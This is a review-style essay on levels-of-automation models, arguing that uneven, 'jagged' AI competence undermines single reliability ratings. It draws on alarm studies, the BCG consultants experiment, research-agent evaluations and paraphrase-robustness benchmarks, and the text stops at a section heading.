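# Uneven AI competence and the failure of fixed reliability ratings in levels-of-automation models

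## How levels-of-automation models use reliability

Levels-of-automation models are schemes for dividing work between people and machines. An engineer designing a cockpit, a nuclear control room or a factory line has to decide how much of each kind of work the machine should do by itself. The models provide a scale from fully manual to fully automatic, and a list of considerations for choosing a point on it. They grew out of research on undersea vehicles and aircraft from the 1970s onwards, and researchers still use them. For example, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) draw on the types of automation and the ten levels in a model from 2000.

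One consideration is reliability, or how often the machine does the work correctly, which designers usually express as a single figure called a reliability rating. Asking for one figure is reasonable for an autopilot or a pressure alarm. It is harder to rate general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, which handle almost any request in text. They can do very well on one task and fail on another that looks no more difficult, their makers revise them often, and their users have little information to help them predict failures. Whether one figure can still help designers decide how much authority to give a machine depends partly on how the older levels-of-automation models used it and how well it worked.

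### Ten levels and four kinds of function

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out the original scale in a 1978 report on remotely controlling undersea vehicles. The wording that later became standard is roughly as follows.

| Level | Division of work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision and takes every action without help |
| 2 | The computer offers a full set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
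| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and its own program settles whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, without regard to the person |

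The big step is between levels 5 and 6. Up to level 5, the computer acts only after a person agrees. At level 6, it acts unless a person objects in time, and at higher levels the person finds out afterwards or not at all.

This scale fits choices and actions better than it fits watching or interpreting. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, addressed this by splitting a system's work into four classes of function and giving each its own level of automation. In air traffic control, radar that tracks aircraft performs information acquisition, and software that predicts whether two aircraft will pass too close performs information analysis. Picking which aircraft should turn is decision and action selection, and sending the instruction is action implementation. One system may therefore automate almost all of its data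 gathering and leave nearly every decision to a person.

The designer then checks each proposed level against two sets of criteria. The primary criteria concern the people who remain in the system, because automating a function changes what they do and can add coordination work. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000), a companion article, lists four: mental workload, situation awareness (the operator's understanding of what is happening), complacency and loss of skill. Reliability is a secondary criterion, along with the consequences of a wrong decision or action and the ease of integrating the automation with the rest of the system.

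Suppose a designer wants software to choose how to keep two aircraft apart, and starts at level 5. He first asks how this would affect the controller: whether approving ready-made solutions lightens her workload, whether she keeps a clear picture of the traffic or starts to approve without looking, and whether she could still solve a conflict by hand after a year. If the answers are bad, he lowers the level to 4 or 3. Next he asks how often the software picks a safe solution and what happens when it doesn't. If it is right 99 times in 100, he might keep it at level 5. If it is right 80 times in 100, he might drop to level 3, where the controller still has to compare options. Because a collision is so serious, he may refuse to go above level 5 at either figure. He then repeats both sets of questions, because a new level changes the controller's workload. The result is a range of defensible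 levels, and the model has no formula for converting a reliability figure into a level.

### What the model assumes about reliability

In their 2000 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues treat high reliability as a precondition, since improvements in workload and awareness are unlikely to survive unreliable automation. They also recognize that reliability is hard to estimate. They point designers to standard engineering methods, including software techniques and fault-tree and event-tree analysis, which calculates the chance of a system failure from the chances of its component failures. But they warn that a figure such as a mean time to failure is only an estimate of an average, and that designers also need to know the spread around it, which can be wide. Large software systems are hard to test exhaustively. Software can also fail while running exactly as designed, in a situation its designer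 did not foresee, and a probability describes such non-random failures poorly.

Others in the field had the same worry. *Lessons Lost*, a MITRE Corporation paper on aviation automation, quotes Charles Billings's 1997 observation that growing complexity makes software harder to verify over the full range of conditions in which an aircraft will fly. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010) addressed uneven reliability more directly in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, written for reviewers of nuclear plant designs in the United States. They noted that reliability is easy to quantify when a system has a simple, well-defined task, but that for a complex function even choosing a measure is difficult, and reliability may differ from one context of use to another. They advised that operators should know in which situations they can rely on the automation, and that displays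 should report its reliability in different contexts.

Even with those cautions, a single reliability rating is useful only under three conditions. Reliability must be roughly uniform across the function, so that the overall figure also applies to the case at hand. It must be stable over time, so that an old estimate still applies to the current machine. And the people who rely on the machine must know how reliable it is.

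Only the last of these is close to explicit in the 2000 model. The designer must estimate reliability, and the discussion of trust concerns operators whose beliefs about a machine determine whether they use it. The procedure implies uniformity and stability. A designer who assigns one level to a function, based partly on one estimate, treats the cases within that function as alike and, by doing so before deployment, assumes the estimate will stay accurate. The model does allow the level to change during operation, which engineers call adaptive automation, but only in response to the operator's workload or the demands of the situation, not to changes in what the machine can do.

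An example shows how much a single reliability rating depends on uniform competence. Suppose the controller's software is right in 99% of encounters between aircraft in level flight and 60% of encounters where one aircraft is climbing, and that 90% of encounters are the level kind. Its rating is then 95%. Its local reliability, the chance that it is right in a particular case, is either 99% or 60%, never 95%. If new routes raise the share of encounters with a climbing aircraft to 40%, the rating falls to 83%. The software is the same, but the case mix, the proportions of easier and harder cases, has changed.

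### How well one figure served conventional automation

A single reliability figure was informative for ordinary diagnostic aids, the alarms and detectors that tell an operator something is wrong. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007), in *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, pooled 35 data points from 20 studies that compared people using an imperfect aid with people who had none. Performance rose roughly linearly with the aid's reliability, and below a reliability of about 0.70, people did worse with the aid than without it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, on cockpit warnings, places the threshold nearer 0.75 and adds that people may keep relying on an aid below it, even though they would do better to ignore it. These thresholds are about as close as the field came to a rule for acting on a reliability rating.

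A reliability rating doesn't distinguish between an alarm that sounds when nothing is wrong and one that stays silent when something is. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested two alarms that had the same rating but tended to make opposite errors. Thirty-two students at the University of Illinois used a joystick to hold a drifting target in place while they watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. On 40 of 80 trials, the gauge went out of its safe range and the student had to press a key. One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect spoken alarm. The other two groups had alarms that were right on 60% of trials, and the experimenters told them which way their alarm tended to err.

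| | Aid prone to false alarms | Aid prone to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trials on which the aid was right | 48 of 80 | 48 of 80 |
| Alarms that were genuine | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 |
| Silences that were correct | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 |
| Students' detection score (d′) | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Students' response time | 1.91 seconds | 0.88 seconds |

The detection score, d′, measures how well a person separates real failures from normal operation, with higher scores being better. Students without any aid scored 3.03 and took 0.82 seconds. The false alarms therefore clearly did harm, while students with the miss-prone aid did not differ detectably from those working alone. With about eight people per group, the lack of a detectable difference is weak evidence that the misses did no harm.

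The second and third rows of the table are more useful to an operator than the first. The miss-prone aid missed four failures in five, but its alarms were always right, and students answered them in 0.37 seconds, as fast as they answered the perfect alarm. Researchers call acting on an alarm "compliance" and leaving the gauge alone during silence "reliance". Joachim Meyer argued in 2004 that compliance should depend only on how often alarms are genuine, and reliance only on how often silences are correct.

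The aid prone to false alarms was always correct when silent, so the students using it could have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet they steered worse than the group with the perfect alarm even on trials when nothing sounded, which suggests they kept glancing down to check. One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that false alarms are so noticeable that they lower trust in the whole machine. These students already knew how their aid failed, so publishing two reliability figures instead of one might not fix the problem.

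Whether false alarms or misses are worse remains unsettled. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, had run the same four-way comparison with simulated drones and an eye tracker, and they also found that a high rate of false alarms drew pilots' eyes to the raw gauges. But *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found that misses were more harmful for cockpit traffic warnings. A designer therefore cannot tell from the figure alone which of two aids rated at 60% is better. The figure itself can also depend on the method of analysis, which can make the software that warns American controllers of coming conflicts between aircraft appear very accurate or very inaccurate.

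Changes in reliability over time also have effects that an average does not capture, but the evidence here gives less support to critics of fixed ratings. In Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, 24 adults steered and managed fuel by hand in a simple flight simulator while a computer monitored four gauges and corrected most of the faults. Participants had to catch the faults it missed. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. For half of the participants, the computer corrected the same number in every block, 14 for some people and 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Average reliability was about 72% in both groups.

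*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people in all. People using a computer whose reliability alternated soon caught more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those using a computer with constant reliability caught a much smaller share, and whether the constant rate was 87.5% or 56.25% made no detectable difference. The gap between the groups opened after about 20 minutes and was significant in every block after the first. The researchers had predicted this result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form an early judgement of a device that always behaves the same way, then stop revising it. The gap disappeared when watching the gauges was the only task, and people then caught the failures efficiently whatever the pattern of reliability.

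People supervised a machine whose reliability varied better than one whose reliability was stable, at least when they were busy. That result deserves weight, but the instability was unusual. The swings were large and came every ten minutes, and each fault the machine missed was visible on a gauge. A person reading a well-written wrong answer has no such gauge. The other finding, that the level of reliability a rating records did not predict how closely people watched, applies more directly to AI.

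### The dispute over levels

Some critics think a better reliability figure would not help much, because levels are the wrong unit of design. Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues made this argument through the 2010s, notably in *Coactive Design* (2014). A level describes how two parties split a function, as though the machine's share could grow only as the person's shrank. But people and machines that work together usually depend on each other within a single task. For example, a robot that can walk across rubble may need a person to point out the safest foothold, and the person can do that only if she can see what the robot is about to try. Johnson and Bradshaw want designers to specify these dependencies by stating what each party must be able to observe, predict and direct in the other.

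Their method breaks an activity into small steps. For each step, the designer records whether a given party can do it alone, can do it but not with full reliability, needs help, or cannot do it, and then whether anyone else could assist. This alternative therefore still requires a judgement about reliability, but the designer makes it for each step rather than for the whole function, and also considers who could catch an error.

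The argument culminated in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* summarised for engineers. David Kaber of North Carolina State University opened the issue by questioning the assumptions behind frameworks of types and levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning went further. In twenty years of studying operators in realistic simulators of complex process control, they had found human factors models of little use in predicting how well people performed. They saw no good reason to keep basing design advice on a model with that record.

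In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the approach he had helped to create. He argued that a trade-off model built on stages and levels, simplified in some places and elaborated in others, could answer some of Kaber's doubts about its use in design. In this model, more automation improves performance while the machine works and worsens it when the machine fails. Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues had found this pattern in 2014 when they combined 18 experiments. The harm from failure rose most sharply once automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions.

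Much of the disagreement is about whether patterns found in small laboratory tasks hold for trained crews in a control room, and simulator results are a serious problem for defenders of the models on that point. This dispute matters less for reliability than one might expect, because a designer who rejects the ten levels still has to decide when a person should check the machine's work, and that requires some idea of where the machine goes wrong.

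### General-purpose models and the word "jagged"

A conventional aid, such as a gauge monitor, does one narrow job on inputs that its designer can list. A language model can summarise a contract, look for the bug in a program and interpret a blood test. In the terms of the 2000 model, all three tasks are information analysis, so a single level and a single reliability rating would cover them all. There is no agreed list of the tasks inside that function, so there is no natural mix of cases over which to average reliability. The company that builds a product on a language model often did not train it, so the people setting the level of authority may have no part in the next revision.

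The usual word for this unevenness is "jagged". It entered the discussion in 2023 with *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Edward McFowland and colleagues. In their experiment, AI help improved management consultants' work on one set of tasks and worsened it on another that looked similar. The frontier is the boundary between the two kinds of task, and it is jagged because it does not follow what people find difficult. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, wrote about the same unevenness in 2024, and The Indian Express credits him with coining "jagged intelligence". That seems right for the phrase, though "jagged" was already in use. The two uses differ slightly, because the 2023 paper concerns the work people produce with AI help, while Karpathy was describing jagged capability in the models themselves, meaning strong performance on some tasks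 and failure on others that look equally hard to people.

Karpathy contrasted AI with humans, whose knowledge and problem-solving skills, he wrote, are highly correlated and improve together from birth to adulthood. Because of that correlation, an examiner or licensing body can set a person a few problems and infer how they would do on others. The inference fails for a system whose abilities do not improve together. In the summer of 2025, The Indian Express recounts, AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A few months later, Anuradha Weeraman, a software engineer in Sri Lanka, asked several leading chatbots whether he should walk or drive to a repair shop 50 metres away, and they told him to walk, even though he had said he needed to take his car there.

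## The consultants experiment: two similar tasks, opposite results

The repair-shop question shows that a chatbot can fail at something easy. The experiment that introduced the jagged frontier measured how badly such failures affect people who use AI at work. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, ran it with academic researchers in the first half of 2023. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) published the peer-reviewed account, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026. Some of its figures differ from those in the working paper that made the study famous.

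The 758 participants were about 7% of BCG's consultants below management level. Each first did a task without AI as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned them to do a second, similar task without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to prompt it. Everyone with AI used the late April 2023 version of GPT-4, through a BCG platform that recorded their prompts and the model's responses. To motivate participants, BCG counted honest effort towards their annual bonuses, withheld that credit from the bottom 5%, and told supervisors which participants finished in the top 20%.

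Of the 758, 385 people worked on launching a new shoe and 373 on a business case about a company's brands. Nobody did both.

### Eighteen steps towards a new shoe

The shoe assignment had 18 steps and a 90-minute limit. Consultants proposed at least ten shoes for a neglected sport or market, picked the best, described a prototype and named it. They then divided the market into segments, planned a focus group, listed competitors, and wrote a press release and a rousing memo to staff. An executive at a large footwear company said the steps almost exactly matched how his firm develops a product. Three business-school students, who did not know which consultants had used AI, graded each answer from 1 to 10.

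| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality (1 to 10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Steps completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Time to reach the last step | 84 minutes | 61 minutes | 65 minutes |

Quality rose by 29.9% with GPT-4 alone and by 33.9% with GPT-4 and the overview. Across the two AI groups, consultants completed 12.2% more steps and worked 25.1% faster. Accounts of the study often give the quality gain as "more than 40%", a figure from the working paper. There, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) reported gains of 38% and 42.5%, using two graders per answer instead of three.

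The size of the gain depends a good deal on who is grading and what they grade. When design students with footwear experience marked all 18 steps, the gains were about 36% and 39%. When students with the same background judged only the creativity of individual shoe ideas, the gains were 11.7% and 14%. With GPT-4 as the grader, they were 17.1% and 19%. The gains were positive under every method, so the direction of the result is secure. But a designer who wanted one figure for how much GPT-4 improves product development would find estimates ranging from about 12% to 39%.

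Weaker consultants appeared to gain the most. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026) reports an improvement of 31% for those in the bottom half on the baseline task and 11% for those in the top half. Some of that difference is probably statistical, because the figures compare people with their own earlier scores, and people who do badly on one short test tend to do better on the next, with or without AI.

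### A case with a trap in the interviews

The other 373 consultants had up to an hour to advise the chief executive of Kleding, an invented company with three brands, for men, women and children. He wanted to know which brand to invest in to increase revenue if he had to choose only one. The consultants received a spreadsheet of each brand's financial results and a file of interviews with company insiders. They had to write a note of 500 to 750 words that named a brand, gave reasons for the choice and suggested how to improve that brand.

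The researchers and BCG adapted the kind of case BCG uses in job interviews so that consultants would be good at it, but GPT-4 would get it wrong when someone simply pasted in the instructions, the data and the interviews. The interviews contain details that change what the spreadsheet's numbers mean, although the spreadsheet appears to contain everything needed for an answer. Anyone who combines the two should reach a different conclusion from GPT-4's. The article does not reproduce the interviews, but to give an invented example, a spreadsheet might show one brand growing fastest, while a store manager mentions in passing that the growth came from a clearance sale that won't be repeated.

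GPT-4 therefore had all the information it needed. According to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, it handled the numbers correctly but missed the insight in the interviews.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultants | 129 | 119 | 125 |
| Chose the correct brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the note (1 to 10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

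Taken together, consultants with AI were right 19 percentage points less often than those without it. The abstract of the published article gives this as "19%", which understates the drop, because going from 84.5% to about 65% is a relative drop of 23%.

Business-school students and BCG consultants who had not taken part scored each note's coherence, judging how clear, persuasive and well supported it was without knowing which brand was correct. AI raised these scores by 17.9%, or by 25.1% with the overview, and it raised them for wrong answers as well as right ones. Among the 105 consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without AI averaged 5.3, and using AI added roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points, for an average of around 7. Correct notes written without AI averaged 6.0, so a manager who judged the notes by their arguments would often have preferred a wrong one.

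That comparison needs some caution, because only 20 of the 105 had worked without AI and the two groups weren't formed at random. AI probably misled some able consultants who would otherwise have been right, and they may write better notes than people who get the case wrong unaided. The higher coherence scores across all the notes don't have this problem, because consultants were randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Those scores are enough to show that good writing was a poor guide to whether the recommendation was correct.

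### Why the consultants went wrong

The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard attributes the errors to over-reliance on AI, which fits the evidence. Most consultants without AI solved the case, so it was within their abilities, and those with AI finished 7 to 12 minutes sooner, with time left. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also say in the working paper that people who did badly with AI tended to adopt its output with little questioning.

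Their detailed measurements of copying, however, come from the shoe assignment. They compared each submitted answer with the closest text GPT-4 had produced, on a scale where 1 means the consultant changed nothing. The most common average score was about 0.87, which a person could get by changing a few words. Consultants who had seen the overview copied more, and those who copied more got higher grades. Leaving GPT-4's text alone was sensible on that assignment but would have produced a wrong answer on the Kleding case.

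The group given an overview of prompting did worst on the case, but the evidence that the training made people worse is weak. The gap of about 11 points between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%, with p-values between 0.08 and 0.10. The researchers also could not tell whether the overview led people to copy more because it taught them to get better answers or because it made them trust the model. The evidence that each AI group did worse than the group without AI is much stronger.

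Most consultants who used AI still chose the right brand, even though the researchers had picked a case that GPT-4 would get wrong. Some did the analysis themselves and used the model only for writing. One consultant in the working paper settled on a recommendation, then gave GPT-4 the supporting facts and asked for a memo to the chief executive. The researchers call people who divide the work this way "centaurs", and those who mix their own work with the model's at every step "cyborgs". The centaurs' approach resembles the step-by-step division of labour that Johnson and Bradshaw recommend in place of levels of automation. But the working paper does not establish that centaurs did better, and centaurs still have to know which steps to do themselves.

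### What a single case can establish

The main limitation of the Kleding result is that the researchers built the case to defeat the model. The result shows that realistic consulting work can contain a task on which GPT-4 makes good consultants perform worse, but not how common such tasks are. If one assignment in 50 were like Kleding, a loss of 19 points on each would lower a firm's overall accuracy by about 0.4 points, which a manager might accept in return for faster work, but if one in three were like it, the loss would be more than 6 points. Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge as an inherent limitation that they tested only one task outside the frontier.

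Such tasks may have been fairly rare even in 2023. The researchers say in the working paper that they found it difficult to design one because GPT-4 was so capable. This is weak evidence about frequency, since they needed a task that people would do well, which ruled out tasks that both people and AI do badly. Still, it counts against reading the experiment as a sign that AI harms a large part of consulting work.

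The claim that the two assignments were equally difficult is also less certain than the study's title suggests. The researchers intended them to be comparable in complexity, and senior BCG staff designed them to be realistic. Eleven managing directors and partners confirmed in a survey that the skills involved matter for BCG's work. None of this measures difficulty on a common scale. The researchers registered their main analyses before the experiment, but the registration did not include the idea of a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail.

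Another problem is that the researchers measured success differently in the two assignments. The shoe work has no correct answer, so graders scored it for qualities such as creativity and persuasiveness. The Kleding case does have a correct answer, and the headline result is the share of people who found it. Graders also scored the Kleding notes for persuasiveness and coherence, and AI improved those scores, so by that measure alone it would have looked helpful on both assignments. A serious GPT-4 error about the footwear market would have lowered a consultant's grade only if a grader noticed it. The researchers reasonably defend using both measures because BCG assesses work the same way, but part of the contrast between the two results comes from having an answer key for only one assignment.

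The experiment also can't show people being caught out as they move from a task that suits AI to one that doesn't. The published article warns, plausibly, that workers may come to harm when AI performs very well on neighbouring tasks. But the consultants who did the Kleding case had not done the shoe assignment and had completed their baseline task without AI, so any trust they had in GPT-4 did not come from watching it succeed earlier in the experiment.

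These objections limit how far the result generalises, but one case is enough to challenge the use of a single reliability rating. In the 2000 model's terms, both assignments consist largely of analysing information and choosing an option. A designer who had tested GPT-4 only on the shoe work would have had good reason to let it recommend options (level 4). On the Kleding case, the same level of authority made the consultants' decisions worse. The designer could have predicted this harm from Wickens and Dixon's threshold of about 70%, but only if they had known GPT-4's reliability on that case.

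### AI research agents in 2026

The April 2023 version of GPT-4 is several generations out of date. Dell'Acqua and colleagues say that a new model may bring any given task inside the frontier, so a current model might well solve the Kleding case. That would not show that current models perform evenly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, offer some evidence on whether they do, from a different kind of work. Their questions came from real research projects, so they usefully complement the Kleding case, which researchers had adjusted until a model failed.

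They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a model that works with tables has shifted away from the data the model was built to handle. Because neither paper was online, the AI could not look up the findings.

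For each question, the team set up an agent, a system that uses a model to carry out a long task with little supervision. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate computing credits for experiments, a computer and access to the web. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as they would conference submissions. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

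The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, collected reviews by email and compiled finished papers. People intervened to fix one software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

The original authors nonetheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They thought the agents' opening ideas were reasonable and similar to their own first attempts. But the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data, gave them up too soon when they ran into difficulty, and never went back to start again. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting shifted data, found that they failed, and argued that no method of that kind would work. Viet Nguyen, who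 graded that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Unlike the Kleding notes, these papers showed clear signs of problems. Both graders complained that the writing was hard to follow. The agents could also send drafts to an AI reviewer, which accepted none of them over fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewer's record doesn't prove it can judge research, because it saw only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

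Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers and may have preferred them. No grader scored a human-written paper for comparison, and the standard was high, since leading conferences reject most submissions. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon start improving itself at a runaway pace. To check whether the fault lay in one model or its software, the team reran the data-shift question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. That agent did better at finding a real dataset to work with, but its experiments were again too small to settle anything, and it made no original contribution. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

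The BCG experiment compared people with and without AI, so it shows where access to a model helped or harmed their work. Kirgis and colleagues studied agents working almost alone, with no comparison group, so their results concern what the systems can do. The unevenness they found is less strange than the Kleding result, because most researchers would agree that a good new idea is harder to produce than a working experiment. It still matters for anyone setting a level of automation for "research", because the agents could handle the engineering but not the judgement, and one figure would cover both.

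Experts in the field did not fully anticipate where the agents would succeed. Before sharing any results, the team surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Their median estimate of the chance of a paper good enough for at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so the rejections were not very surprising. But nine of the eleven who answered the question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

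## The same task in different words

Defenders of single ratings could fairly reply to the evidence from consultants and research agents that "consulting" and "research" may be too broad, and that one rating would do for each narrower kind of task. Researchers can test this by changing only the wording of a single question. If a model answers correctly in one wording and wrongly in another, sorting tasks more finely will not remove the unevenness, because the subject and the right answer stay the same.

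### Three scores from one set of questions

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, usually with one wording per question. A model's original accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly in that wording. To measure the effect of wording, researchers write several paraphrases of each question and score the model on every version. The best-case share is the share of questions the model gets right in at least one wording, and the reliable share is the share it gets right in every wording.

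Suppose model A answers ten questions, each in the original wording and in four paraphrases.

| Number of questions | Original wording | Four paraphrases | Share of wordings right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Right | All right | 100% |
| 1 | Wrong | All right | 80% |
| 2 | Right | Two right, two wrong | 60% |
| 2 | Wrong | All wrong | 0% |

The model's original accuracy is 70%, its best-case share is 80% and its reliable share is 50%. Over all 50 answers it is right 35 times, or 70%. But its local reliability on each question is 100%, 80%, 60% or 0%, so the 70% figure is not accurate for any single question.

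Model B answers seven of the questions correctly in every wording and the other three wrongly in every wording, so it scores 70% whichever wording is used. Model A has the same benchmark score but answers eight of the questions correctly in at least one wording. Model A is therefore better for a user who can recognise a right answer and rephrase until one appears, while model B is better for a user who needs the right answer however she asks.

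### How far wording changes the result

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at the University of Maryland calculated these figures for 13 models in *Same Question, Different Answers*, using two benchmarks of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, varying sentence structure or tone, and two automatic checks removed those whose meaning seemed to have changed. The researchers switched off random sampling, so a model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time.

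The results below are for TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which many people hold false beliefs. Qwen3 is a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the number after the name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | At least one wording | Every wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3% | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.2% | 61.3% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
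| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 55.8% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.4% | 49.9% | 68.3% | 31.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.7% | 38.6% | 63.0% | 16.9% |

Rewording the questions changed average accuracy by less than 4 points for every model in the table. The gap between the best-case and reliable shares was much larger, from 27 points for GPT-4.1 to 46 for Qwen3-4B. On SimpleQA, a set of short and difficult factual questions, GPT-4.1 answered 38.3% correctly in the original wording, 49.2% in at least one wording (the best-case share) and 25% in every wording (the reliable share). The mathematics results are harder to use because the paper gives two different reliable shares for the same models, such as 70% and 87.2% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

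Both the best-case and the reliable share depend on how many paraphrases the researchers try. Each extra wording gives the model another chance to succeed on a task it had always failed, or to fail on one it had always passed, so the gap between the two shares can grow but not shrink. The 27-point gap therefore applies only to GPT-4.1 on this set of paraphrases, and is not comparable to a gap from a study that used three wordings or thirty.

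Faghih and colleagues interpret the best-case share as a measure of knowledge that a model contains but can't always retrieve. They argue that a model is very unlikely to answer an open question correctly by chance. That is reasonable for a question such as the capital of France, but less so when only a few answers are plausible. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a program that guessed at random on each of seven wordings would be right at least once on 87% of the questions. Lucky guesses inflate the reliable share much less, and that share is also more useful to a designer who is considering letting a machine act without a check.

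In the July paper, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both in the original wording and by majority vote across the wordings, yet its original and majority answers fell into different categories on 23% of questions. The researchers sorted answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so the 23% includes questions on which the model switched between a wrong answer and declining to answer. Their other figures imply that majority voting lost a correct answer on about 5.7% of questions and gained one on about another 5.7%, which left the score unchanged. The other half of the 23% didn't affect the score, though a user would notice the difference between a confident error and "I don't know".

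As a remedy, the team also tried having models paraphrase each question before answering it. On part of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models, usually by one to three points. However, several models also stopped declining questions they couldn't answer. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%.

### Equal accuracy, unequal reliability

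Three months later, the same group published a fuller way to describe a model's results in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They define a question's accessibility as the share of its wordings that a model answers correctly. In the ten-question example, the last column gives model A's accessibilities as percentages. The group then draws a curve, R(τ), which gives the share of questions whose accessibility is at least τ, for any threshold τ between 0 and 1.

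For model A, eight questions have an accessibility of at least 0.6, so the curve is at 80% up to τ = 0.6. It then drops to 60%, because only six questions reach 0.8, and to 50% for thresholds above 0.8. The left end of the curve is the best-case share and the right end is the reliable share. The area under the curve is the average accuracy over all wordings, which is 0.6 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 70%. Model B's curve is a flat line at 70%, so the area under it is the same.

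The shape of the curve determines which model is better for a given use. Suppose a user asks each question twice, in wordings drawn at random. Model A gives at least one right answer on 76.4% of questions and two right answers on 63.6%. For model B, both figures are 70%. With two attempts, these figures always add up to twice the average accuracy, here 140%, so if two models have the same average, the one that does better when one right answer is enough does worse by the same amount when both must be right. Faghih and colleagues prove a more general result for any number of attempts. If two models have the same average and their curves cross once, the one whose curve starts higher is at least as good when a single success is enough, and the other is at least as good when every attempt must succeed.

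Real models behave this way too. The researchers tested 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks. On 902 GSM8K questions, four models had original accuracies within 2.8 points of one another and almost identical best-case shares, but their reliable shares differed by up to 11.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 13.7), a gap unlikely to be due to chance. On BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software tools correctly, GPT-5.4-Mini and Qwen3-1.7B had nearly equal averages. With five wordings per request, GPT-5.4-Mini led by 9.6 points when all five had to succeed and trailed by 6.8 points when only one had to.

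That choice corresponds closely to a level of automation. If a person or a test program checks each tool call and can send it back, the Qwen model handles more requests but makes about 28% more attempts. If the calls take effect unchecked, GPT-5.4-Mini is safer. A designer who had only the average would have no reason to prefer either model.

Large reversals of this kind are less common than the headline result suggests. In 53% of the 118 pairs of models with averages within 2 points of each other, the better model depended on whether the rule required one success or all five. But in most of these pairs at least one of the two differences was small, and only eight pairs showed statistically significant gaps of more than 2 points in both directions. Ordinary accuracy works well for ranking models that are far apart, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is typical. For the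 median model on TruthfulQA, the benchmark's own wording gave the opposite result from most of the other wordings on 15.3% of questions.

### Whether wording is really the cause

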